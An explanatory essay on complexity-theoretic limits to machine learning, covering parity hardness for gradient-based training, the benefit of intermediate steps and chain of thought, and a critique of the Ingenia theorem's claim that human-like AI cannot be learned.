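According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated, whereas Paturi was surprised. Experts had disagreed about a hypothesis that hundreds of papers took for granted. P ≠ NP remains unproven too, although belief in it is more widespread and has a longer history of failed attempts behind it.

### A conjecture that became a theorem

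By contrast, four weeks later, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjectured limit, VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Valiant had introduced this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both use every possible product of one entry from each row and column. The *permanent* adds all the products, and the *determinant* adds some and subtracts others. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

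A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A standard shortcut still finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let most of the products cancel. Under the new theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because computing it over ordinary numbers takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

This limit does not depend on any unproved assumption, so no later algorithm can overturn it as the new algorithms overturned ETH. But it covers only methods that add and multiply. A computer can also inspect a number's digits, as radix sort does, and the theorem does not rule out a fast method that does so.

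*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* argues that the refutation of ETH makes unconditional limits more important, but it describes proving them for general computers as far beyond current techniques. An unconditional proof that improper learning is hard would need to establish such a limit for general computers. It would also prove P ≠ NP, because improper learning would be easy if P equalled NP.

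## Parity: a limit that depends on how the learner is taught

Every known limit on improper learning rests on an unproved assumption. Researchers have proved a limit without such an assumption for one common way of training neural networks. Like the bound on comparison sorting, it applies only to methods that get their information in a particular way.

The standard example is *parity*. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits. A string's label is "odd" if it has an odd number of ones in the chosen positions, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to label new strings. With 100 bits, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible choices of positions.

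### Solving parity with algebra

Take three bits, and let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for each position that belongs to the secret choice and 0 for each that does not. Suppose the string 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even. If odd counts as 1, even counts as 0, and 1 + 1 = 0, the examples become equations:

- s1 + s2 = 1
- s2 + s3 = 1
- s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels s1 and s2 and leaves s3 = 1. The middle equation then gives s2 = 0, and the top one gives s1 = 1. The secret positions are the first and third.

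This method is *Gaussian elimination*, and it works just as well for 100 bits. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong rule fits 110 random examples with probability 2^−110. There are fewer than 2^100 wrong rules, so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. (The PAC formula gives about 7,400 examples for 1% error at 99% confidence, because it allows for rules that are only slightly wrong.) *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a running time that grows as m × n² for solving m such equations on n bits. That is about a million bit operations here, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

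### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns studied a more restricted learner in the 1990s. In his *statistical query* model, the learner gets averages instead of individual examples. It can ask for the average of any quantity that depends on a string and its label, such as how often the label is odd when the fifth bit is 1. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ.

A learner can tell almost nothing about parity from averages. In the three-bit case, the label matches the first bit on four of the eight strings, even though the label depends on both the first and third bits. It also matches the third bit on four, and the parity of the first and second bits on four. The correct parity rule matches on all eight, and no other parity rule matches on more than half. With 50 secret positions, a learner that has guessed 49 correctly gets the same feedback as one that has guessed none.

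Cleverer questions help only a little. For any question with answers between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² rules can change the answer by more than the tolerance τ, and a learner that gets the uninformative answer can rule out only those. It therefore needs roughly 2^n × τ² questions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Averaging a million examples gives a tolerance of about 0.001, at which learning a parity rule on 100 bits takes about 10^24 questions.

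Gaussian elimination avoids the limit because it adds individual equations together, and an average over many examples no longer contains the individual equations.

### What gradients reveal

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a neural network. It computes the *gradient*, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Since the loss is an average over examples, the gradient is too.

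Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient depends on the rule behind the labels. Let H be a set of possible rules, no two of which are correlated, and pick the true rule from H at random. At any fixed setting w of the weights,

Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for the true rule and the average gradient over all the rules. G(w) bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For parity, |H| is 2^n, so the typical distance is at most G/2^(n/2). This limit is about G/33,000 with 30 bits and G/10^15 with 100 bits, while the 32-bit numbers common in computing are precise to only about seven digits. The weights then move in almost the same way whatever the secret positions are. A deeper or wider network does not help unless G becomes enormous.

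The experiment in the same paper used a network with one hidden layer of 10n nodes, which is large enough to represent every parity rule. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as n grew. At about 30 bits, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable training time. The researchers attribute this to uninformative gradients rather than local optima.

Concluding from this bound that gradient descent cannot learn parity requires care, because the impossibility proofs add a tiny error to each gradient. Rounding errors are not adversarial, but *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that an earlier version of the proofs holds only if an adversary chooses the errors in certain ways.

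Engineers also rarely average over all the data, instead using *stochastic* gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon observe in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the 2017 paper does not prove that this method fails. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity rule from gradients on random inputs.

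*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that the loophole depends on batch size and precision. An average of b yes-or-no values changes in steps of 1/b, so a learner that receives the average with an error below 1/(2b) can work out the exact count. From enough such counts, it can recover individual examples and then imitate any other learner, including one that uses Gaussian elimination. Doing this with a neural network requires initial weights designed for the purpose. In practice, networks start from random weights, and in the parity experiments they behave much as the averaging model predicts.

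### Rules that depend on only a few bits

The limit is much milder when few positions matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits in which two, three or four positions determined the label. They tried batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With a suitable learning rate, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of its 25 runs.

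The number of training steps grew roughly as n, the number of bits, raised to a power proportional to k, the number of relevant positions. This is close to the best that statistical queries allow, which is roughly n^k. For 30 bits and four relevant positions, n^k is 810,000. For 1,000 bits and ten relevant positions, it is 10^30, so the same kind of training would take far too many steps to be feasible.

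The error usually stayed near chance for most of a run and then fell suddenly. Random search does not explain this pattern, because it would sometimes succeed very early, and none of a million runs did. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient had been gradually strengthening the relevant weights all along, before this affected the error. A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that training has permanently failed.

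### Wrong labels

Gaussian elimination has its own weakness, because one false equation can spoil the whole solution. Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels at random. With 100 bits, the learner can pick 100 examples, solve for the parity rule, check it against other examples and start again if it fails. All 100 labels will be right about once in 38,000 attempts, which is manageable. With 1,000 bits, the learner needs 1,000 correct labels, which happens about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts.

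Better algorithms exist, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time at a constant noise rate. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardness of this problem as a foundational assumption in cryptography.

Noise affects averages far less. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces every correlation with the label by a fifth, so a learner that uses statistical queries needs only somewhat more examples. Kearns developed the statistical query model to produce noise-tolerant learners. Gradient descent has the same advantage, and Barak and colleagues report that their results also hold with noisy labels.

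Parity with noisy labels seems to be hard for every learner that sees only strings and labels, while parity with clean labels is hard for only some of them. Researchers can easily misjudge which case they are in. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, considers a version in which each string contains only k ones. Two standard methods for predicting whether such a problem is hard, both based on restricted classes of algorithms, predict hardness at every noise level when there are fewer than a certain number of examples. Gaussian elimination is outside those classes, and it solves the problem when fewer than about one label in n is wrong.

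### Teaching the steps

A teacher can remove the difficulty without changing the network or the rule. Suppose the secret positions are 2, 5, 6 and 9, and a string has 1, 0, 1 and 1 in those positions. The running parity after each one is odd, odd, even and odd. If the teacher supplies these intermediate results for every example, the learner can find the positions one at a time. At each step, it looks for the bit that gives the next result when combined with the previous one. A 100-bit string has only 100 candidates. The right one matches every time and the others match half the time, so averages are enough to tell them apart. Finding 50 secret positions takes at most 5,000 such comparisons.

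Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the benefit in an experiment with pictures. Each picture contained a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to predict whether the number of downward-sloping lines in a group of pictures was odd or even. When they trained it only on the answer for the group, it learned the task for groups of one or two pictures but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also gave it the direction of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

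Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* for a rule that depends on a secret half of the bits. The teacher supplies the parity of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. A simple network that reads a sequence one item at a time can then learn the rule in a polynomial number of updates, whereas full gradient descent without the intermediate results needs exponentially many.

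Errors in a chain add up, but only modestly. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step, so a chain of 100 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, gives a wrong answer at most 1% of the time.

They also tested a *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models, at the size of Google's 2018 model BERT. It easily learned the 32-bit task when trained with intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

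The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, if the teacher labels each small step of the computation. These functions include the decryption circuits that Kearns and Valiant used to show that improper learning is hard. A network could learn to decrypt RSA from examples that show each multiplication, but those examples would also reveal the secret key.

### Chain of thought

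A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Writing these steps makes some functions easier to learn and also lets a transformer compute functions it otherwise could not.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of k secret bits in a single update if each step during training starts from the correct earlier results, a method called *teacher forcing*. If the model has to continue from its own earlier results, early errors overwhelm the useful part of the gradient. They solved this by running extra random strings through the model and blocking later steps until the earlier ones produced something informative. Learning then took log2(k) updates, or five for 32 secret bits.

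Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 secret positions, a model trained only on the final answer stayed at chance. A model trained on the steps, without teacher forcing or self-checks, improved on the early steps but never on the final answer. Adding either one led to a full solution. But Kim and Suzuki had fixed in advance the part of the model that combines two bits into their parity, so training only had to find which positions to combine, and even the self-checking model learned from correct labels for every step.

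In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried to identify more generally which tasks need such help. They define a task's *globality degree* as the smallest number of input symbols a learner must look at together, if it already has a count of how often each symbol appears, to learn anything useful about the answer. For parity on k secret bits out of n, with k at most half of n, the degree is k. If the model writes out the running parity, the degree falls to 2.

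They conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when this degree stays constant as the input grows. Their proof covers only the task of telling, from a list of connections, whether three marked points lie on one large loop or on three separate ones. They proved that gradient descent over all the data fails on this task, and that letting the model write intermediate steps does not help if nobody supervises those steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture.

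Supervised steps helped in their experiments, but models often failed on problems that needed more steps than the training examples did. Abbe and colleagues reduced these failures by letting the model see only the question and its latest result at each step. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could then solve ones of 50 to 55 bits.

### When nobody supplies the steps

Most of these results assume a correct label for every step in every example. Recent work examines what a learner can achieve with fewer labels or none.

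Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to find the parity of all the bits in a 50-bit string. This rule has no secret positions, but networks still struggle to learn it from answers alone. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always gave their most likely output, which was an immediate guess. But when the researchers sampled from the models' output probabilities, a quarter of the outputs contained the full working and the correct answer, which showed that the models had learned the steps.

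Worked examples must make up more than a third of the data before the model's most likely output is a worked answer. Let p be their share. A worked answer always begins with the first bit of the string. The model cannot predict the short answers, which match that bit half the time. Among answers that begin with the first bit, worked ones are therefore the majority when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, or when p exceeds one third.

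Reinforcement learning shifts this balance. Attempts that show the working are right, while guesses are right only half the time, so each round of training on only the correct attempts doubles the ratio of working to guessing. A ratio of 1 to 3 becomes 2 to 3, which is above the threshold. Even if only one example in a thousand shows the working, nine rounds are enough. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost at once. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole procedure takes polynomial time as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare.

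Here, reinforcement learning made the model use steps it had already learned from its data. Finding new combinations of steps is harder. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies a transformer that can carry out single steps but cannot yet chain them reliably, and is rewarded only for the final result. It proves that training succeeds for chains up to a fixed length. For longer chains the gradient becomes almost zero, but supervising each step overcomes this.

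Rewarding every step also works. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), by Bochen Lyu and colleagues, proves this for parity. However, someone must be able to check every step.

*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. In a task with six multiplications, a search that started from a random strategy and used only the final reward reached a perfect score without ever accepting a change that lowered the reward. A transformer that imitated each strategy in turn could also move from one to the next without losing reward in 159 of 180 steps. The researchers chose successful runs to study, and six multiplications is a short chain, so the result does not show how well the search would work on longer chains.

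Seeing the intermediate steps is not always enough either. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers examples from several people who compute the same function in different ways. Its proof uses a cipher whose decryption function can be computed by two methods. In one, every intermediate result is yes whenever the answer is yes, and in the other, every intermediate result is no whenever the answer is no. If each person contributes only the cases where their own steps all match the answer, the steps add no information beyond the answer, and learning is as hard as it would be without them.

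### Where useful steps come from

The parity theorems rule out only one way of learning parity, which is to train a network end to end on final answers, using averaged and slightly inexact gradients, when the label depends on many randomly chosen positions. The same networks learn parity quickly from intermediate results, and Gaussian elimination learns it quickly when the labels contain no errors. The theorems therefore do not show that neural networks cannot learn parity or that parity is hard to learn.

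One objection is that the teacher in these experiments already knew the answer. The running parity reveals the secret positions, and Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that someone who fully knows the target does not need to learn it. For many of the tasks that make up general intelligence, such as recognising a table, nobody could write out the steps, and for an open scientific problem nobody knows them yet. Wies and colleagues leave open whether labels for only a few steps would give a similar advantage.

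The strength of this reply depends on how closely a task resembles parity. Networks learn to recognise objects from final labels alone, because an imperfect rule still beats guessing and training can improve it gradually. In parity, every rule except the right one does no better than guessing. Missing steps therefore matter most for tasks that need a long chain of reasoning, where one error ruins the result and only the result can be checked. Mathematics needs long chains of reasoning, but people have written down many worked proofs, and software can check a formal proof line by line. A scientist who spends ten years on a theory records far fewer of the steps, and may be able to test the theory only at the end.

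A system can also solve a parity problem without learning the rule through its weights. A language model that has learned algebra and programming from text can write a Gaussian elimination program and run it on 110 new examples. People would have to do much the same, since nobody can find 50 secret positions by looking at strings and labels.

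## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned

The limits described so far concern artificial targets such as parities and ciphers, which people cannot learn from examples either. A limit on learning to behave like a person would matter much more. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove one. Its theorem states that using examples of human behaviour to learn a program that behaves even slightly like a person is NP-hard. The theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

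For the sake of argument, the paper accepts *computationalism*, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. It argues that nobody can find such a program by learning in a realistic amount of time. Thinking machines may therefore be possible in principle, but the paper quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

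The argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can freely draw examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and they come from the same distribution that the system will face in use. Ingenia can also freely use any possible machine-learning method. Real engineers must rely on text from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what circumstances.

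The standard for success is very low. Ingenia's method may fail nearly every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. When it succeeds, the resulting program only has to act like a person slightly more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this easier version of the task is intractable, the real task must be at least as hard. They describe their result as a lower bound on the real-world difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

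The formal version, *AI-by-Learning*, gives the learner a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D. The task is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits. The distribution D determines how often each situation turns up and what people do in it.
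- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s, so the left-hand side is the probability that it does something human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.
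- δ(n) is the probability, over the random choice of examples, that the learner finds a good enough program.
- K is the memory available for storing the program.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and a person might show any one of 64 of them in a given situation. Choosing at random then gives a human-like behaviour 6.25% of the time. If an algorithm has to beat chance by one percentage point, being human-like 7.25% of the time is good enough.

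The margin and the success probability can be much smaller than that. They only have to be *non-negligible*, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. If n = 1,000 and d = 2, the minimum is one in a million.

Ingenia can choose which class of programs to search, provided that the class can express at least simple devices such as logical circuits or basic neural networks. The class may consist entirely of programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the program rather than running it.

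### The reduction

To prove that AI-by-Learning is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem they call *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which they take from Hirahara's theorem about short programs. The input is a size k and a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k labels every example correctly.
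- **Chance:** every program of size at most k, however slow, is right at most a negligible amount more than half the time.

The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds, and it is NP-hard even though the cases are very different. The negligible amount is the one in Hirahara's theorem, which can be about 10^−30 for strings of 10,000 bits.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

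1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is right each time, so the chance level is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program is clearly right more than half the time, and "chance" if it is not.

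In the perfect case, a good program exists, so Ingenia's method must sometimes find one that beats chance. In the chance case, no such program exists, so the method cannot return one. For example, if the method succeeds in one run out of a hundred and its program is right 51% of the time, about 460 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. Testing each run's program on about 215,000 fresh examples is enough to tell 51% from 50% reliably. The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

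Unless BPP contains all of NP, no polynomial-time procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the *Ingenia theorem*.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any attempt to learn human-like behaviour will take an astronomical amount of time and data as situations approach the complexity of real life. They argue that companies build AI systems with tractable methods, or with slower methods that are stopped early, and that neither can solve an intractable problem. These systems must therefore deviate greatly from human behaviour and fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Van Rooij and colleagues call them "decoys" and consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, in the next few decades.

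The paper maintains its conclusion despite the impressive performance of current systems. It argues that AI can look human-like in casual tests, but that rigorous tests reveal the differences. It also warns that engineers tend to mistake "better than the previous system" for "accurate".

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers cannot escape the theorem by building the mind in pieces, with one system for language, another for perception and so on. If engineers could tractably build and combine the pieces, the argument goes, they could tractably build the whole, which contradicts the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues also think that capacities such as language and reasoning are intractable to learn individually, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They cite a 2021 study by Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, which concluded that cognitive scientists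 face an intractable task too when they observe how a system behaves and try to infer what mental processes could plausibly produce the behaviour.

van Rooij and Guest restated the result in a 2026 article for psychologists, which lists mistaking AI systems for minds among the traps to avoid. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence. The article treats the theorem as established and does not discuss the main objection to it, which had been public since 2024.

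### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) raises that objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, D is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Their appendix therefore assumes a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned human behaviour might fail on these other distributions. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to the contradiction that the proof needs.

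To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, the same mathematics implies that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

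Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular list of conditions hard to satisfy because 3-SAT is NP-hard. Each condition in the list might have only two alternatives, and a fast method exists for all such lists.

The hard sources in Hirahara's proof are encrypted coin tosses, which are nothing like everyday life. Each source has a set of keyholders, each with a long random key. To make an example, someone tosses a coin, splits the result into one piece per keyholder, and encrypts each piece with that keyholder's key. Only certain groups of keyholders can recover the result by combining their pieces. The encrypted pieces are the "situation", and the result of the toss is the correct "behaviour". A program can predict the tosses if it contains the keys of one of these groups. A short program therefore exists only if one of the groups is small, and finding out whether there is such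 a group is NP-hard.

Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like this, and the theorem's standard of beating chance suggests that it mostly doesn't. The labels in the vault example are fair coin tosses, so a program that always gives the same answer does no better than chance. In conversation, though, a person might say "Sorry, could you say that again?" in almost any situation, while nearly all random strings of the same length are gibberish. A program that only ever prints this sentence therefore beats chance by a wide margin and meets the theorem's standard for conversation, although Van Rooij and colleagues believe that current AI systems fail to meet it. Counting only sensible sentences as possible behaviours would raise the chance level, but the all-purpose reply would still fit more situations than a randomly chosen sensible sentence.

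The proof requires that some efficient procedure be able to generate the examples, so the distribution is not completely arbitrary. This restriction excludes very little, because efficient procedures can generate ciphers and strings that no person would ever produce. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has nonetheless treated it as significant.

The same problem undermines the claim to a lower bound. Ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task only if every difference from that task makes the problem easier. Perfect data and a low standard for success do make it easier, but requiring the learner to cope with every efficiently generated source may make it much harder. The idealized problem could therefore be intractable even if the real task is not.

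The proof does establish that no efficient learner can learn every efficiently computable rule, if the usual assumptions hold. Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Valiant's 1984 paper.

### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Anyone who wants to repair the proof faces three difficulties.

The first is to define human-like behaviour mathematically, since nobody can prove a reduction to a problem that has no exact definition. The complexity theorist Cristopher Moore has a more basic doubt. In Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026), he says it is unclear whether the brain as a whole is trying to solve mathematically well-defined problems at all.

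Defining human behaviour exactly would create a further problem. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program produces this behaviour and that it may run in polynomial time. If it does, AI-by-Learning is not intractable for that one distribution, because a learner that always returns this program would succeed, even though nobody knows how to write the program. A repaired theorem would have to cover a family of possible minds, all consistent with what engineers already know about people, and prove that no efficient learner can succeed on all of them.

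A second way to repair the proof is to look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, including ciphers, so a complete record of what they do would contain some inputs and outputs that are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the record includes what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Guerzhoy also suggests that people may carry out only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the training data include computer code for these algorithms, a learner can use it.

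If a record of human behaviour omits the steps that produced it, the behaviour can be impossible to learn for uninteresting reasons. For example, someone might encrypt messages with a *one-time pad*, a secret list of random bits used once and thrown away. Without the list, no learner can predict the encrypted messages, and neither can another person. Saving the proof would require finding a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned and that a generally intelligent system needs.

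The third difficulty is inductive bias. No learner suits every kind of target, but a learner can suit one kind, as the design of convolutional networks suits photographs. The Ingenia theorem covers learners with any bias, because each fails on some source. A repaired theorem would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour, or at least that engineers cannot find one that does. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a bias, but notes that nobody has proved that we won't.

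Van Rooij has sometimes stated the result more cautiously. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online magazine about language and literature, reported on a talk that presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions when they choose a network design.

### The limit on program size

The proof also depends on the limit K. Suppose the vault has 100 keyholders and each key is 1,000 bits long. All the keyholders together can open the vault, so a program of about 100,000 bits that contains every key always predicts the coin tosses. If some group of 20 can also open it, a program of about 20,000 bits is enough.

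With K at about 20,000 bits, the learner has to find such a group among some 5 × 10^20 possible groups of 20. With K slightly above 100,000 bits, it can avoid this search by using Gaussian elimination, because the label is just the parity of certain input bits. In this example, elimination takes around 10^15 bit operations, which an ordinary computer could finish within a day. (The actual proof needs longer keys, but the same reasoning applies.)

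So the source is hard only for a learner that must return a program nearly as short as possible. Engineers have no such obligation.

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say Ingenia can buy more memory but then faces the same problem with a larger limit, K′. Engineers who expect machine learning to produce general intelligence assume that their methods will keep working as K′ grows.

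This is correct for AI-by-Learning as a whole. For larger limits, there are different sources whose shortest good programs only just fit, and some of those sources are hard. Raising K from 20,000 to 100,000 bits makes the original vault easy, and someone would have to build a bigger vault to make the problem hard again. But human behaviour does not become more complicated when the limit rises. If computationalism is true, one program of fixed length produces it in situations of every size. The reply about K′ therefore works only if the distribution can change along with the limit, so it depends on the same assumption that Guerzhoy rejects.

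Of the two objections, the one about program size is easier to answer. If secure ciphers exist, there are sources that no efficient learner can learn, however long its program is. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore drop the size limit if they replaced their assumption that BPP does not contain NP with the stronger assumption that some cipher is secure. The resulting theorem would still be about arbitrary sources, because its hard cases would come from ciphers.

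### From NP-hard to astronomical

Even if learning human behaviour were NP-hard, it would not follow that it takes an astronomical amount of computation for situations of the size that people deal with. The inference would be reasonable if the computation required doubled with every added bit, since faster computers would then hardly help, as Moore explains on Brain Inspired.

However, NP-hardness implies only that the number of steps eventually outgrows every polynomial, provided that BPP does not contain NP. That growth can be much slower. For example, 2^(n^0.1), where n is the number of bits in a situation, also outgrows every polynomial, but it is only about 16 when n is a million and does not reach 10^30 until n is 10^20. The true number of steps could be far higher, but the theorem does not establish how high.

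Researchers used to get more definite estimates from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. Those estimates would have been weak here anyway, because translating 3-SAT into a learning problem makes the problem larger, which reduces the lower bound.

Van Rooij and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that no tractable method "exists or can exist", because the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), nobody has a viable approach to settling whether P equals NP.

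The claim about data has less support than the claim about time. In a later paper, Guerzhoy suggests that van Rooij and colleagues may be thinking of language models as *n-gram models*, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the last few. Such a model needs exponentially more text as it uses more preceding words. The Ingenia theorem, however, is about computing time. By the PAC formula, a large but not astronomical number of examples, about 110 trillion, is enough to learn a program the size of a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights, with an error of 1%.

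Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations no matter how much they improve. That could be true even of an excellent system. About 10^30 different situations can be described in 100 bits, so a program that behaved like a person in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10^28.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do because its results are mainly about deterministic, fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. The Ingenia theorem also covers methods that make random choices, and hardness can matter a great deal in practice. For example, it can prevent someone who has lost the key to an encrypted disk from recovering the data. The post's point about full generality does apply to the theorem, since Ingenia's method has to work for every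 source.

### Testing for human-likeness

A theorem about arbitrary sources does not show how a particular AI system will do in a test. The prediction that AI systems will behave differently from people under rigorous testing could still be true, and should be judged on the evidence.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a human-like persona, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that this is not a rigorous test. Five minutes is short, and participants chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

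Centaur, a system that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a closer match to Ingenia's task. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also made useful predictions for some experiments that differed from those in its training data. So a learner can learn a good deal about human behaviour from examples, at least in the simple situations that psychologists study.

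Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who had previously argued for more severe tests of such models, then looked for situations in which Centaur would not behave like a person, and quickly found some. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could achieve. The prediction was right in this case, and a system that predicts human choices well in one set of experiments can be very unlike people in another.

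However, it is hard to say what would count against the prediction. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. On that view, a failed test confirms the theory, but a passed test does not count against it because the test must have been too easy. It would be fairer to agree in advance on the tests and on how far one person's behaviour may differ from another's.

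Their concern about psychology depends only partly on the theorem. Two programs can sort every list identically using different methods, so a system that behaves like a person need not work like one. Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, published an article on the 2026 paper that illustrates this with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides.

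Other researchers are more optimistic about using AI to study the mind. Yovel (2025) argues that AI can help answer basic questions in psychology because it generates human-like representations of what people see and think. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that researchers can now build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition, and then work out how the models do it. The tide-table comparison is weaker against the second proposal, because researchers can inspect a neural network and experiment on its parts, while a tide table contains only predictions.

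This dispute is about whether AI can explain human thought, but a system can have general intelligence without explaining human thought or behaving like a person. Centaur remembers more digits than people do, which makes it a poor model of human memory, but a better memory wouldn't prevent a system from handling the tasks that people handle. Similarly, a system that made none of the usual human mistakes in arithmetic would fail a strict test of human-likeness.

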